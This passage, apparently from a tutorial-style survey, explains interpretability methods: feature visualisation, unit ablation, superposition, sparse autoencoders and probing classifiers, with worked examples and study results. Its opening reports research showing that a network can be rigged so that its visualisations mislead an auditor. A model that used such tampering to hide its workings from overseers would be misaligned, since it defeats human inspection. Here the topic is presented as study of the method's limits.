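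Geirhos and colleagues attached such circuits to all the units in the last layer of Inception-V1. This let them shuffle the pictures among the units, or make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet dropped only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E made a few mistakes.

A second way to manipulate the pictures needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units with a threshold too high for any photograph to reach. During visualisation, these units activated and determined the picture. In one layer of ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

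Both tricks require control over the network. A company hiding something from an auditor might have that control, but most researchers visualise networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for these networks. If a picture of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. They tested this in an unmodified Inception-V1, using pictures for units in the last layer, where each unit is known to stand for one class. They scaled similarity so that the activations for two photographs of the same class score 1 and those for photographs of different classes score 0. The pictures scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were no more like those for real cats than like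 those for pizzas or aeroplanes.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how a network processes natural images. Their evidence supports this for the last-layer units they tested, though less directly than it may seem, because their measure compares all the units in a layer, including many that may contribute little to the "cat" score. A synthetic image could activate the few units that matter for that score and still differ from photographs in most of the others. But a researcher who relies on the picture would need evidence beyond the picture itself to show this.

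Their theoretical result limits what anyone could learn from such pictures, even perfect ones. They assume that a user knows the input that maximises a unit's activation, the input that minimises it, and the activation at both, and must predict the activation for some new input. Without further knowledge, the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum, which can be wrong by half the range. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't reduce that worst-case error.

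Even two weighted sums can defeat the user. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

f(x1, x2) = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2

g(x1, x2) = 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at (0,0) and their maximum of 1 at (1,1), so the pictures of their extreme points are identical. At (1,0), however, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A user who sees only the pictures cannot even tell whether the activation there is closer to the maximum or the minimum. If the function had only one input and the user knew it was a straight line, the two extreme points would determine it. Geirhos and colleagues list only this case and that of a constant function as ones where exact prediction works.

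Like the impossibility theorem for heatmaps, this theorem covers only the worst case. It also leaves out other evidence available to a researcher, such as photographs that activate the unit weakly or moderately. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses and testing these by other means.

### Selective units and important units

Even if a unit's pictures and labels are right, and it does respond much more strongly to one class of object than to others, the network may not depend on it more than on other units. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), by Morcos and colleagues, tested this by ablating units. In simple networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage done by ablating it was only 0.095, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In convolutional networks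 trained on photographs, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) concludes from this that the units a network needs are as likely to be ambiguous as clearly tuned.

One reply is that overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance for a single class, as it did in the ablations for ski resorts. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* also compared real units with random mixtures of units. The real units were more specialised for particular classes, which suggests that the individual unit is not an arbitrary choice. But the difference between the two was small for overall accuracy.

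Redundancy makes ablation experiments hard to interpret. If two units both detect snow and either one is enough, ablating one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that snow detectors are unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that removing only one unit at a time may explain why studies disagree. It cites an experiment by Amjad and colleagues that ablated several units together and found some benefit from selectivity. Ukita found in 2018 that removing units selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

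Ablation also tests a network in a state it was never trained for. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos avoided this by adding a penalty on class selectivity to the training loss, so that the network had to learn its task with less selective units from the start. Researchers can then test whether reducing selectivity hurts performance without having to remove any units.

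### More features than units

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, distinguish this property of a unit from superposition, a property of a layer. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has units. This can work if only a few of the features are present at once.

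Take a layer with two units, u1 and u2, that has to represent three features, "dog", "car" and "tree". Unlike the output of a ReLU, these activations may be negative, as they may be in the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Each feature gets a direction, that is, a particular pair of activations, and the three directions are 120° apart:

dog = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

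If several features are present, their pairs are added together. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies u1 and u2 by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products, and applies a ReLU.

| Present | u1 | u2 | Reading for dog | Reading for car | Reading for tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
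| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can represent three features without error if only one feature is present at a time. When two are present, the reading for each falls by half, and when all three are present, all the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. Many features of language are probably like this, since any one topic or word is absent from most texts.

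A search for single-unit detectors would misdescribe this layer. u1 looks like a dog detector because the input that maximises it is a dog, but ablating u1 also lowers the readings for cars and trees from 1 to 0.75. Ablating u2 leaves the reading for dogs unchanged and makes cars and trees indistinguishable. No unit is dedicated to cars. The three features are easy to find only by looking along the three directions.

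The natural reply is that Zednik's conditions should apply to directions instead of units. A direction is a weighted combination of units, so it fits his allowance for small groups if only a few weights matter, though in a large layer hundreds might. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* explicitly assumes that features line up with individual units. The rotation experiment on AlexNet, where mixing the units made 80% of the matched concepts disappear, suggests that this assumption is partly true for some networks. The same layers could still hold further features in other directions.

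### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

There are infinitely many directions in a layer, and nobody knows in advance which ones the network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find candidates. It takes the activations x of one layer, turns them into a much longer list of numbers z, and tries to rebuild x from that list. Each number in z is called a latent, and each latent zⱼ has a direction dⱼ in the original layer:

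x̂ = b + z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant, and m is often 16 to 64 times the number of units in the layer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z1| + |z2| + … + |zm|)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity term, penalizes every active latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This term should lead the autoencoder to use a few latents for each input, ideally one for every feature present. Without it, the autoencoder could copy x through any number of uninformative combinations of latents.

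If the autoencoder has learned the three directions above and receives the dog activations (1, 0), the dog latent can rebuild them by itself. The sparsity term keeps that latent slightly below 1. Minimising (1 − z)² + λz gives z = 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 for λ = 0.2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the largest latents and setting the rest to zero.

The objective can also reward the wrong features. Dog and car together give (0.5, 0.87), and rebuilding this from the two separate directions takes two latents of size 1. If the autoencoder instead learns a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), for "dog and car", it needs only one latent of size 1, which halves the sparsity term. If the pair is common in the training data, the autoencoder may therefore use a latent for it, even though the network only added two separate features.

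A large sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands of latents, too many to describe by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Korznikov and colleagues have one model read up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and write a short description, such as "math expressions". A second model gets this description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. The test resembles the one Zimmermann and colleagues gave people. It measures how well the description predicts when the latent is active, but not whether that activity affects the output.

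Sparse autoencoders had early successes. Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Huben and colleagues (2024) used them to find features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers. Other researchers extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, two of the leading language models of 2024. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that put such features to practical use. In one, by Marks and colleagues, they helped to find a bias in a classifier and remove it. In the other, ablating features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when there were few labelled examples.

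### Interpretable features in random transformers

A latent with a good description might reflect something the network learned, or a pattern in the text that any network would pass along. To distinguish these cases, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They automatically labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder.

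In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly, and for the largest model the curves overlapped. The test can produce low scores, however. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token fresh random numbers each time it occurred, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation, and scores fell to about chance. Training made a visible difference in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in one-layer transformers.

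A latent that is active only for the word "serendipitous" is easy to find and describe in either a trained or a random network, probably because random weights scramble a word's representation the same way each time. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that these layers hold more abstract features. In random models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

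The features of trained and random networks differ, but the average interpretability score does not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues' result therefore means that a high score, the evidence most often offered for a latent, cannot show that training produced the latent. They explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain classifiers

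Kantamneni and colleagues ran a more practical test of whether a sparse autoencoder isolates the concepts a language model uses. If it does, its latents should make it easier to detect a concept in the model's activations, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline came from a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they trained a classifier on selected latents and compared it with ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations. The simplest of these, logistic regression, turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability.

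They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. Adding the latent-based classifiers to the practitioner's options should help if they are ever the right choice. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance also didn't improve when there were few examples, or unequal numbers of positive and negative ones. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than the latent-based classifiers when training data was mislabelled and when test data was of a different kind from the training data.

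For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the score dropped to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" fit the texts it came from but was too broad.

Earlier work had been more favourable to latent-based classifiers because the comparison was uneven. When a latent-based classifier can use the highest activation anywhere in a text and its competitor can use only the last token, the latent-based classifier does better on 19.6% of tasks. This falls to 8.7% when the competitor can also use the whole text.

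The latents did help with exploring data. One of them seemed to conflict with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical but marked as correct. On the examples that a panel of three language models judged to be mislabelled, this latent was more accurate than logistic regression. However, logistic regression could also have revealed that the labels were faulty. Latents are convenient because each comes with a description and can be inspected on its own, but in these experiments they rarely revealed anything that a simpler method could not.

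### Do the directions match the network's features?

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features they were made from. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the autoencoder's latents against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs they tested explained 71% of the variation in the activations. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

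Working with real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with partly random versions. One version, in which each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It also did at least as well as the fully trained one when researchers used the latents to edit facts in the model.

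This comparison is less damaging than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or an angle of up to 37°. In the layer's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that can move 37° can reach about 0.6 with almost any target, so it can still learn a great deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from over 0.7 to about 0.6. The fixed version still detected single concepts well, probably because some of its 73,728 latents will match a given concept by chance.

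The tests themselves vary in quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. At some settings, two of its measures gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Chanin also trained four similar variants three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction, which the artificial data show is a poor guide to whether the features are right.

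In image models, researchers can compare a sparse autoencoder's latents with features that people have labelled. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching latent changed. Autoencoders of moderate size did best and those with more latents could do worse, so adding latents until every feature has one may not work.

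### A direction that affects the output only when someone edits it

A good description covers only the first of the three conditions for a detector. Establishing causal efficacy also requires intervening on the latent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe the common mistake of replacing the layer's activations with the edited reconstruction. This also removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and that loss alone may change the output. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original activations and adding only the difference that the edit makes to the reconstruction.

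Even then, the latents are not always the best directions to edit. In one benchmark the survey discusses, researchers tried to make a language model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed as the difference between two average activations scored 84.5, while the same procedure applied to latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the latents alone.

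A successful edit can also mislead, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024. Suppose that unit a is 1 for questions about France and 0 otherwise, but doesn't affect the output. Unit d strongly affects the output but is 0 for every ordinary input. The direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two units equally, is active exactly when the question is about France, because unit a is active then. If we start with an input where both units are 0 and raise its activation along this direction to the level of a question about France, both units become 0.5. The output changes because d is no longer 0.

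Without the edit, the network never uses d, so this direction plays no part in how it answers questions about France. By the usual tests, the direction still counts as a detector, because it responds reliably to the feature and changing it affects the output. Measuring d on ordinary inputs would expose this error, since d is 0 for all of them.

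## How a diagnostic classifier reads information from a network

In diagnostic classification, researchers first choose a piece of information, such as how many brackets are still open in a formula, and then train a classifier, also called a probe, to predict it from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well on new data, the information can be decoded from the activations. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder instead have to work out what its directions stand for after training it.

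### The procedure

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes the classifier as a function g that maps the activations of one layer to a predicted value ẑ of the chosen variable z. An experiment usually runs as follows:

1. Choose the variable z and a rule that gives its correct value for every input, or for every time step if the network reads its input piece by piece.
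2. Run the trained network on many inputs, and record the activations of one layer together with the correct values of z.
3. Fit the classifier to some of these pairs, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
4. Measure how well the classifier predicts z for the remaining pairs.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses a separate classifier for each layer of a language model. One variable the classifiers predict is the number of open brackets, from 0 to 10, after each step of a bracket puzzle. Each classifier is fitted on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%.

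The classifier is usually linear. If z is a number and the layer has activations h1 to hn, the classifier computes

ẑ = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + wn·hn + b

and the fitting procedure picks the weights and the constant b that make the average squared error smallest. If z is a category, the classifier computes one such sum, sₖ, for each of m categories and turns the sums into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ))

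Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem. The search for the best weights therefore cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

In the small XOR network, let z be 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Unit h2 has activation 0.5 at (1,1) and 0 for the other three inputs, so the classifier ẑ = 2·h2 predicts z correctly for all four inputs. A classifier with a yes-or-no output could instead test whether h1 exceeds 1.5, which is true only at (1,1). A correct prediction therefore does not show which unit the network itself relies on.

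The same hidden layer also shows why the classifier has to be tested on new data. The classifier has four adjustable numbers (three weights and b) and there are only four possible inputs, so it can reproduce any labels. If the four inputs, in the order of the earlier table, get the arbitrary labels 3, 7, 1 and 4, then 3 − 2·h1 − 2·h2 + 6·h3 matches all of them. A classifier fitted to a large layer carries the same risk, even with many examples. The early layers of Inception v3 have a few million activations each, so Alain and Bengio fitted their classifiers to a fixed random subset of these, partly to save memory and partly to avoid meaningless fits.

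### Early experiments

Several groups developed the method at about the same time. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and other properties of words from word embeddings. In 2016 researchers applied the method to image classifiers, vectors that represent whole sentences, and networks that do arithmetic.

Alain and Bengio, who studied image classifiers, compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places without affecting it. In ResNet-50, they used probes to predict the class of a photograph from successive layers. The probes' error was 99% at the input and fell almost steadily to 31% at the deepest layer probed.

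A layer computed only from the previous one cannot contain more information about the photograph, but Alain and Bengio explain that later layers arrange the information more conveniently. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to a page of computer code for a lion picture. The code contains more information, but only the picture would help a person who has to escape from a lion.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues tested sentence vectors, which represent a sentence of any length by a fixed number of values. They trained classifiers to predict how many words a sentence had, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. They used 150,000 Wikipedia sentences for training, 25,000 for tuning the classifiers and 25,000 for testing.

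Nobody had designed the vectors to record sentence length. One type came from a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. With enough values per vector, the classifier put the sentence into the right one of eight length bands 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. Another type was the average of the vectors for the individual words. The classifier still reached 45% to 65% on these, even though averaging would seem to discard the number of words. This is probably because the values of word vectors scatter around zero, so the average of many tends to lie closer to zero than the average of a few.

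### Reasons for keeping the classifier simple

Adi and colleagues used a classifier with a hidden layer. A linear classifier would probably have had more trouble with the averaged vectors, because a vector's distance from zero is not a weighted sum of its values. Many researchers still prefer linear classifiers, because a classifier with a hidden layer can learn to compute a feature, such as the XOR of two values, that the network itself never computed.

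Now let z be 1 if exactly one input is on, and suppose a researcher tries to predict z directly from x1 and x2. No linear classifier can do this, as the proof about single-layer perceptrons showed. A classifier with a hidden layer can, since it could be a copy of the small network, but the researcher would learn nothing about the network under study from its success, because the classifier would have done the whole computation itself. A linear classifier can predict z from the network's hidden layer, using h1 − 4·h2, so the hidden layer must have done the part of the computation that a weighted sum cannot do.

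*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the general worry that a large classifier may "learn the task" instead of reading the answer. Larger classifiers also need more training data. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues instead argue for the most complex classifier, because they think it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Researchers should use a powerful classifier to find out whether any trace of a variable survives in a layer. But they have reason to use a simple one if they want to know what the network's next step could easily pick up, because each unit in the next layer also begins with a weighted sum.

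A simple classifier can miss information stored in an unexpected format. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compared several classifiers that predicted a language model's answers to the steps of word problems. The classifier it calls linear did poorly, while logistic regression and a classifier with a hidden layer both reached about 92% in the best layers. Logistic regression also relies on weighted sums, so the linear classifier presumably failed because it assumed that a single weighted sum rises evenly with the number. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that past successes with linear classifiers do not explain why a deep nonlinear network should store information in a form these classifiers can read.

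### A network that evaluates nested arithmetic

Alain and Bengio, like Adi and colleagues, predicted a fixed property of the input. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) instead used classifiers to test which procedure a network follows. Their paper, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, extends their 2016 workshop paper.

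They invented a small arithmetic language whose words are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, the plus and minus signs, and the opening and closing brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so each expression has exactly one reading. An expression with nine numbers contains 33 symbols.

One kind of network in the study received the bracket structure ready-made and had to work through it from the innermost bracket outwards. For recurrent networks, which receive one symbol at a time, the procedure was unknown. After each symbol, a recurrent network computes a new hidden state (the activations of its hidden layer) from that symbol and the previous hidden state. Hupkes and colleagues analysed a design called the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, in which each hidden unit's activation is a mixture of old and new:

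h(t) = u(t)·h(t−1) + (1 − u(t))·c(t)

Here h(t) is the activation after symbol t, and c(t) is a candidate value computed from the symbol and the previous hidden state. The gate u(t) lies between 0 and 1. When u(t) is near 1, the unit keeps its old activation, and when it is near 0, the unit takes the candidate. Another gate controls how much the previous state affects the candidate.

The network had 15 hidden units and computed its answer as a weighted sum of their activations after the last symbol. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 such networks, each on 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers). Most networks could also handle lengths missing from the training data, although their errors grew as expressions got longer. The researchers chose the best network for analysis.

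### Two strategies, symbol by symbol

Hupkes and colleagues wrote down two procedures that give the right answer while reading from left to right.

The recursive strategy evaluates each bracketed expression before combining it with what came before. At an opening bracket, it stores the current result and the pending operator and restarts from zero. At a closing bracket, it retrieves them and combines the old result with the new one.

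The cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, so it always has a running total for the expression so far and never has to set a result aside. It needs a variable called the mode, which is plus if the next number should be added and minus if it should be subtracted. A minus sign flips the mode, and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. The strategy stores the mode at each opening bracket and restores it at the matching closing bracket.

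Zednik explains the difference with the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), which equals −1. The full sequence is as follows.

| Symbol | Recursive: current result | Recursive: results put aside | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | − |
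| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | + |

After reading the 3 in 5 − (2 − 3), the recursive strategy has computed 2 − 3 = −1 but hasn't yet subtracted that from 5. The cumulative strategy has subtracted 2 from 5 and then added 3, because the second minus sign cancels the first, and has reached 6. Both strategies give 6 as the final answer, so the answer alone can't show which one the network uses. The intermediate values differ and can show this if a classifier is able to read them from the network.

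### What the classifiers predicted

Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear classifier to predict the recursive strategy's current result after every symbol, one to predict the cumulative strategy's running total, and one to predict the mode. The classifiers were linear so that they would only read information out of the hidden state.

The cumulative values were much easier to predict. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and target values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. The classifier for the mode was right 98% to 100% of the time for expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% of the time for those with nine.

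A correlation of 0.52 is weak evidence that the network also tracks recursive results, because a classifier could predict some of those results from a network that tracked only the running total. The two strategies have the same value after five of the 13 symbols in the table, and after every symbol in a fully left-branching expression such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), where all the opening brackets come first.

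The classifiers for the cumulative strategy did extremely well on left-branching expressions, but the recursive strategy predicts the same results there. They did poorly on fully right-branching expressions, such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))), where the two strategies differ. The evidence for the cumulative strategy therefore comes mostly from expressions with a mixed structure.

Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that the right-branching result does not fit the cumulative strategy. In these expressions all the closing brackets come at the end, so the strategy never uses a mode it has stored, and they should be the easy ones. The workshop version, *Diagnostic Classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016), called the same result consistent with expectations because right-branching expressions demand more memory. That is true of the recursive strategy, which has to store a result at every bracket,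 but the later paper is correct about the cumulative strategy.

The network's own errors, which were much larger on right-branching expressions, may partly explain the classifier's poor predictions for them. After the last symbol, the classifier has to predict the answer to the whole expression, and the network's own output is also a weighted sum of the 15 activations. If that output is wrong, a linear classifier is unlikely to do much better. This would explain poor predictions at the end of an expression, but not necessarily in the middle.

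The predictions also changed too smoothly. In the table, the running total stays at 5 for four symbols and then drops to 3, but the classifier's predictions changed after every symbol, including brackets. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the network takes in each number gradually, and that a refined version of the cumulative strategy would fit better. Some of the smoothness could come from the classifier, because its prediction is a weighted sum of the activations and changes whenever they do, unless the changes cancel. Veldhoen and colleagues also reported relatively high errors for very short expressions, in the running total for single numbers and in the mode for expressions with two numbers.

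The results are strong evidence against the idea that the network finishes each bracket before moving on. They support something like a running total, though Hupkes and colleagues claim only that the network's strategy "roughly approximates" this cumulative strategy.

### From accuracy to a claim about the network

According to Hupkes and colleagues, a classifier's high accuracy in predicting the values indicates that the network computes the information, while low accuracy suggests that the hidden state does not represent it.

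The rule relies on two inferences that need separate support. The first is that if a classifier can decode values from the activations, the network computes those values. High accuracy shows only that the values are available in the activations, and sentence length was also available in the averaged sentence vectors, as a by-product of averaging. The second is that if a classifier cannot decode the values, the network does not represent them. Low accuracy shows only that this kind of classifier, with this amount of data, could not find them.

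Adi and colleagues had already interpreted a classifier's failure more cautiously, as a sign that the property is either missing from the vector or not there in a useful form. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* likewise allows that information may be present but not linearly accessible, and adds that a probe tests for information whether or not the model uses it. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, go further and distinguish four claims that are combined in a single accuracy figure, including that the model's output depends on what the classifier found.

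### Information spread over many units, and the need for a hypothesis

Before using classifiers, Hupkes and colleagues inspected the 15 hidden units one at a time. Two of them changed sharply whenever the mode switched from plus to minus. One had a negative weight in the final answer, and the other hardly contributed to it. A third unit might have marked how far a minus sign reached. The researchers could not tell from the plots whether the network computed the mode, and they noted that such inspection becomes less useful as networks grow.

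A diagnostic classifier can combine information from all the units in a layer, so there is no need to search for a unit dedicated to one feature. In the layer described earlier, with two units and three features, a classifier trained on labelled examples could learn the direction for cars. Zednik regards this as the method's main advantage over feature detectors, since large networks are likely to use distributed representations.

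Hupkes and colleagues expected the method to work on larger networks and more realistic tasks, which they had not yet tried. *Under the Hood* (2018) soon applied it to language models, to study how they track whether a verb should be singular or plural. Researchers have since returned to arithmetic with much larger models. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) describes a linear classifier for the intermediate product, 9, in expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), linear classifiers predicted sums and carried digits with over 90% accuracy from the activations of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights. Their accuracy reached 80% from around layer 24, while a method that applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations found nothing useful before layer 30.

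Classifiers can also show where in a text the information becomes available. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) studied two quantities that the model has to combine. Linear regression predicted one almost perfectly from the activations at the 27th token, and the other from those at the 57th. Predictions from the swapped positions were poor, and for one quantity they were worse than always guessing the average.

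The method is limited because researchers have to specify the variable beforehand. Zednik objects that they must already understand in detail which programs the network might be running. Hupkes and colleagues could compare a recursive and a cumulative strategy because people know how to do arithmetic and can write down both. The smooth predictions suggest that the network was following some third procedure, close to the cumulative one, but the classifiers could not identify it. Researchers would have to work out what values that procedure produces after each symbol and train a new classifier on them.

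## Whether the network uses the information a classifier can read

Hupkes and colleagues could predict a running total from the activations of their arithmetic network, but this does not show whether the network used that total to produce its answers. Three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the information can be decoded from the activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, so its output would change if the information were missing or different. The strongest is that the activations represent the information, which means roughly that they stand in for some feature and guide the network's behaviour accordingly. An accurate classifier is direct evidence only that the information can be decoded.

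### Reading x1 from the small network

In the small XOR network, h3 copies x1 but does not affect the output. The classifier ẑ = h3 predicts x1 correctly for all four inputs. The output depends only on h1 and h2, which have the same activations at (1,0) and (0,1) even though x1 differs between those inputs. A classifier that uses only h1 and h2 can therefore predict x1 correctly for at most three of the four inputs.

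The network uses the input x1, because h1 and h2 depend on it, but it doesn't use the separate record of x1 in its hidden layer. Anyone who claims that a network uses some information therefore has to specify which activations they mean.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even high accuracy can be misleading about what can be decoded from a network, because a classifier with enough training data may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a classifier's success could come from memorising words. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. They trained classifiers on about 40,000 sentences to predict a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags.

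For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is no help with such labels, so a classifier has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

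| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three classifiers are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also got almost 93% of the meaningless tags right, so its success on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made the classifier much more selective. Dropout, a common way to restrain a classifier by switching off random parts of it during training, did not help here.

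Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that a classifier can use a word's identity to guess its part of speech.

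*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task depends only on the classifier. In its experiments, this accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random network instead of a trained one. Low accuracy on the control task can therefore also mean that the vectors make words hard to identify, which fits Hewitt and Liang's own explanation of the difference between layers.

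Other researchers measure the effort a classifier needs. In 2020 Voita and Titov proposed counting the information needed to transmit both the classifier and the labels it predicts. A classifier that memorises thousands of words needs a long description, so it scores badly even if its predictions are right. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing accuracy against complexity, because researchers can easily game either measure alone.

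*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies control tasks to networks that track quantities such as parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. When the labels of whole sequences were shuffled, accuracy on parity stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while classifiers with the real labels reached at least 99.97%. Memorisation cannot explain a gap of that size. But a highly selective classifier can still read information that the network does not use.

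### Information that the task did not require

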